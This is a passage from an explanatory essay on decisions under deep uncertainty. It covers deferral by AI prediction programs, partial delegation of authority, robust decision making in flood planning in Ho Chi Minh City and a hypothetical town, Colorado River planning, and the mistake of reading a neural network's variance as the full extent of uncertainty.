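People may also judge badly when to trust a program. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made predictions with the help of a risk-assessment program. They could not accurately judge the quality of their own predictions or the program's, and did not adjust their trust to how well it performed. Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one study, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022, that tested how abstaining programs affect the people who take over. In that study, people could do better when they were told that the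 program had deferred but not what it had predicted. This suggests that the mayor should ask the hydrologist for her opinion before showing her the 4 per cent.

Some decisions leave no time for a handover. Ruggieri and Pugnana give the examples of collision detection and medical emergencies, where they recommend reporting the uncertainty or using it to trigger a fixed rule. Declining to answer is itself a choice in such cases, because if the program gives no answer at one minute to nine, the residents stay in the town.

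Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes giving a program partial authority. An organisation acts on

α × (the program's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (the standing recommendation),

where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises or falls with the evidence about the program. If the program recommends ordering 2 buses, the emergency plan recommends 10 and α is 0.25, the town orders 8. Dixon bases trust mainly on outside checks and keeps it separate from the confidence that the program reports. Since the town has no outside checks for eastern storms, it would give the program little authority tonight.

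He compared his method with five simpler ones, mostly on simulated data. It scored highest when the program was fragile, improving or good. When the program was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly fell back on the standing recommendation did better. His method had an advantage throughout, because all the scores used the objective it is designed to maximise.

### Testing plans against many futures

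Decision analysts often begin with a plan instead of a forecast. In robust decision making, a method from RAND researchers, they ask which futures would make the plan fail and whether they can improve it. The parties first agree on their goals, the plans to compare, what nobody can predict, and a model that connects them. Analysts then test each plan under many combinations of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, and revise the plan.

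The town could do this on a small scale before the next storm. Suppose it counts a plan as successful in a given future if the expected loss is 50 or less. It considers flood chances of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, first assuming that no flood would cut the road, then assuming that every flood would.

| Plan | Successes if the road stays open | Successes if floods cut the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
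| Stay | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Move the vulnerable | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Evacuate everyone | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

Evacuating fails in every future where floods cut the road, and in no others, so one remedy is to clear a forest track as a second way out. If the track adds 5 to the loss from evacuating but makes the road unnecessary, the loss is 45 in all ten futures and the plan never fails. Planners can find this improvement without settling the probability of a flood.

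Lempert, Kalra and colleagues (2013), in *Ensuring Robust Flood Risk Management in Ho Chi Minh City*, applied the method to a canal district of the city. Planners had designed new drains from the forecasts available in 1999, but days with more than 100 millimetres of rain had since become three times as frequent. The researchers tested the drains in 1,000 futures with different combinations of rainfall, Saigon River level, population and other conditions. They counted the plan as a success in a future if flood risk stayed lower than before the drains for both poor and better-off residents.

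It succeeded in the best-estimate future, where rain was 20 per cent more intense and the river 30 centimetres higher, but in only 36 of the 1,000 futures. In about three-quarters of them, the risk rose for both groups. A statistical search found that in the clearest cluster of successes, rain intensity rose by less than 6 per cent and the river by less than 45 centimetres. These figures are not exact limits, because the best-estimate future belonged to another cluster, but the scientific evidence suggested that rain intensity and river level could both exceed them by mid-century.

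The researchers then added other measures, such as capturing rainwater, raising homes and moving people out of the worst-affected areas. With all of these, the plan still worked with rain up to about 35 per cent more intense and a river up to 100 centimetres higher. An adaptive plan, which started with some measures and added the rest if needed, was almost as robust and could cost less. Lempert and colleagues did not use regret to compare the plans. They lacked cost data, and people disagreed about how hard each measure would be to carry out, so it was difficult to identify the best plan in each future.

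This kind of analysis suits a flood wall or a standing evacuation plan better than the mayor's decision tonight. The systems engineer Jan Kwakkel writes that decisions a few days or weeks ahead, in a stable environment, involve much less uncertainty than decisions about infrastructure that will last for decades. He was replying to a reader of his post *Managing deep uncertainty* on the blog Integration and Implementation Insights.

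### Who chooses the futures?

The town's ten futures have no probabilities, but counting successes treats them all as equally important. Moving the vulnerable ranks first only because floods cut the road in half of the futures. If the town drops those five, evacuating everyone succeeds in all of the other five and moves from last place to first. A Bayesian could fairly say that the town has assigned probabilities without admitting it. Similarly, the 36 successes in Ho Chi Minh City depend on the researchers' decision to test increases in rain intensity of up to 60 per cent. A narrower range would probably have produced a larger share of successes.

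Lempert and colleagues can reply that they do not treat 36 in 1,000 as a probability. They say they do not know how likely each future is, and they use the futures to find the conditions in which the plan fails. They ask how plausible those conditions are only after that. They still have to judge likelihood, but they do so at the end, when people can focus on the few conditions that matter.

A reader of Kwakkel's post objected that people who can list scenarios can usually say something about which are more likely. Kwakkel replied that this is often untrue when the parties have different beliefs. He also could not see how to assign a meaningful probability to a choice of method, such as the method for converting global climate projections into local ones. He added that people can agree on an action for different reasons, so they may not need to agree on the probabilities.

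The same reader warned that robustness could encourage excessive caution, since a stagnant economy can be very stable. Kwakkel accepted this and said that a plan must also perform well. For example, evacuating by the town's forest track succeeds in all ten futures, but it costs 45 even when the chance of a flood is 10 per cent and staying would cost 10. The limit of 50 that the town set at the start determines whether that counts as robust or wasteful.

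Disputes about which futures to test also arise in current planning, such as the new rules the United States is drafting for the Colorado River. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge, scientists have no consensus on how likely different river flows are. Analysts tested each option against 400 sequences of flows, according to an abstract from RiverWare, the software behind the river model. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported that some experts thought the draft's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change would bring.

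Testing plans against a wide range of futures may not find one that works in all of them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the final statement released in July, warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries may not stabilise the reservoirs. The seven states that share the Colorado River had also failed to agree on long-term rules. The agency therefore prefers a ten-year framework that it can adjust as conditions change or if the states reach a deal.

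### Passing a network's variance to planners

Engineers and planners both speak of uncertainty, so one group could easily give its numbers to the other by mistake. Suppose the engineers report tonight's average forecast of 4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The planners treat this as the full range of their uncertainty about eastern storms and run 1,000 futures within two standard deviations of the average, from 1.2 to 6.8 per cent. Staying is best in every future because all the probabilities are below 20 per cent, so the planners declare it robust.

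They have tested the plan 1,000 times against nearly the same assumption. The futures they tested leave out the second hydrologist's estimate of 30 per cent, at which moving the vulnerable would be better. They also leave out floods that cut the road and disagreement among residents about the losses.

Weytjens gives a formula that shows what a network's variance contains. If a network predicts a quantity, such as how far the river will rise, and engineers run it several times with dropout, the variance is

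σ² + (the variance of the network's answers across the runs).

Here σ² is the network's estimate of the noise variance. If σ is 10 centimetres and the answers have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the total variance is 100 + 25, which gives a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres. If the second hydrologist is right about the slopes and the river rises a metre more than the network predicted, the error is about nine standard deviations, which a planner who trusted the variance would have treated as practically impossible. Weytjens also points out that a network cannot estimate the noise where it has no observations.

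The mistake can also make planners worry too much. A network may output a large variance for a well-understood river only because the local rain is erratic. If the town has good records of that rain, its problem is closer to Knight's risk, and an insurer could price it without running scenarios.

The engineers would do better to send the forecast with its record on familiar storms and a warning that none of those storms came from the east. The planners could then test the evacuation plan under each hydrologist's account of where eastern rain goes. The networks' variance could help them set the range of outcomes within each account, if they had reason to trust it there, but it could not measure how far apart the two accounts are.
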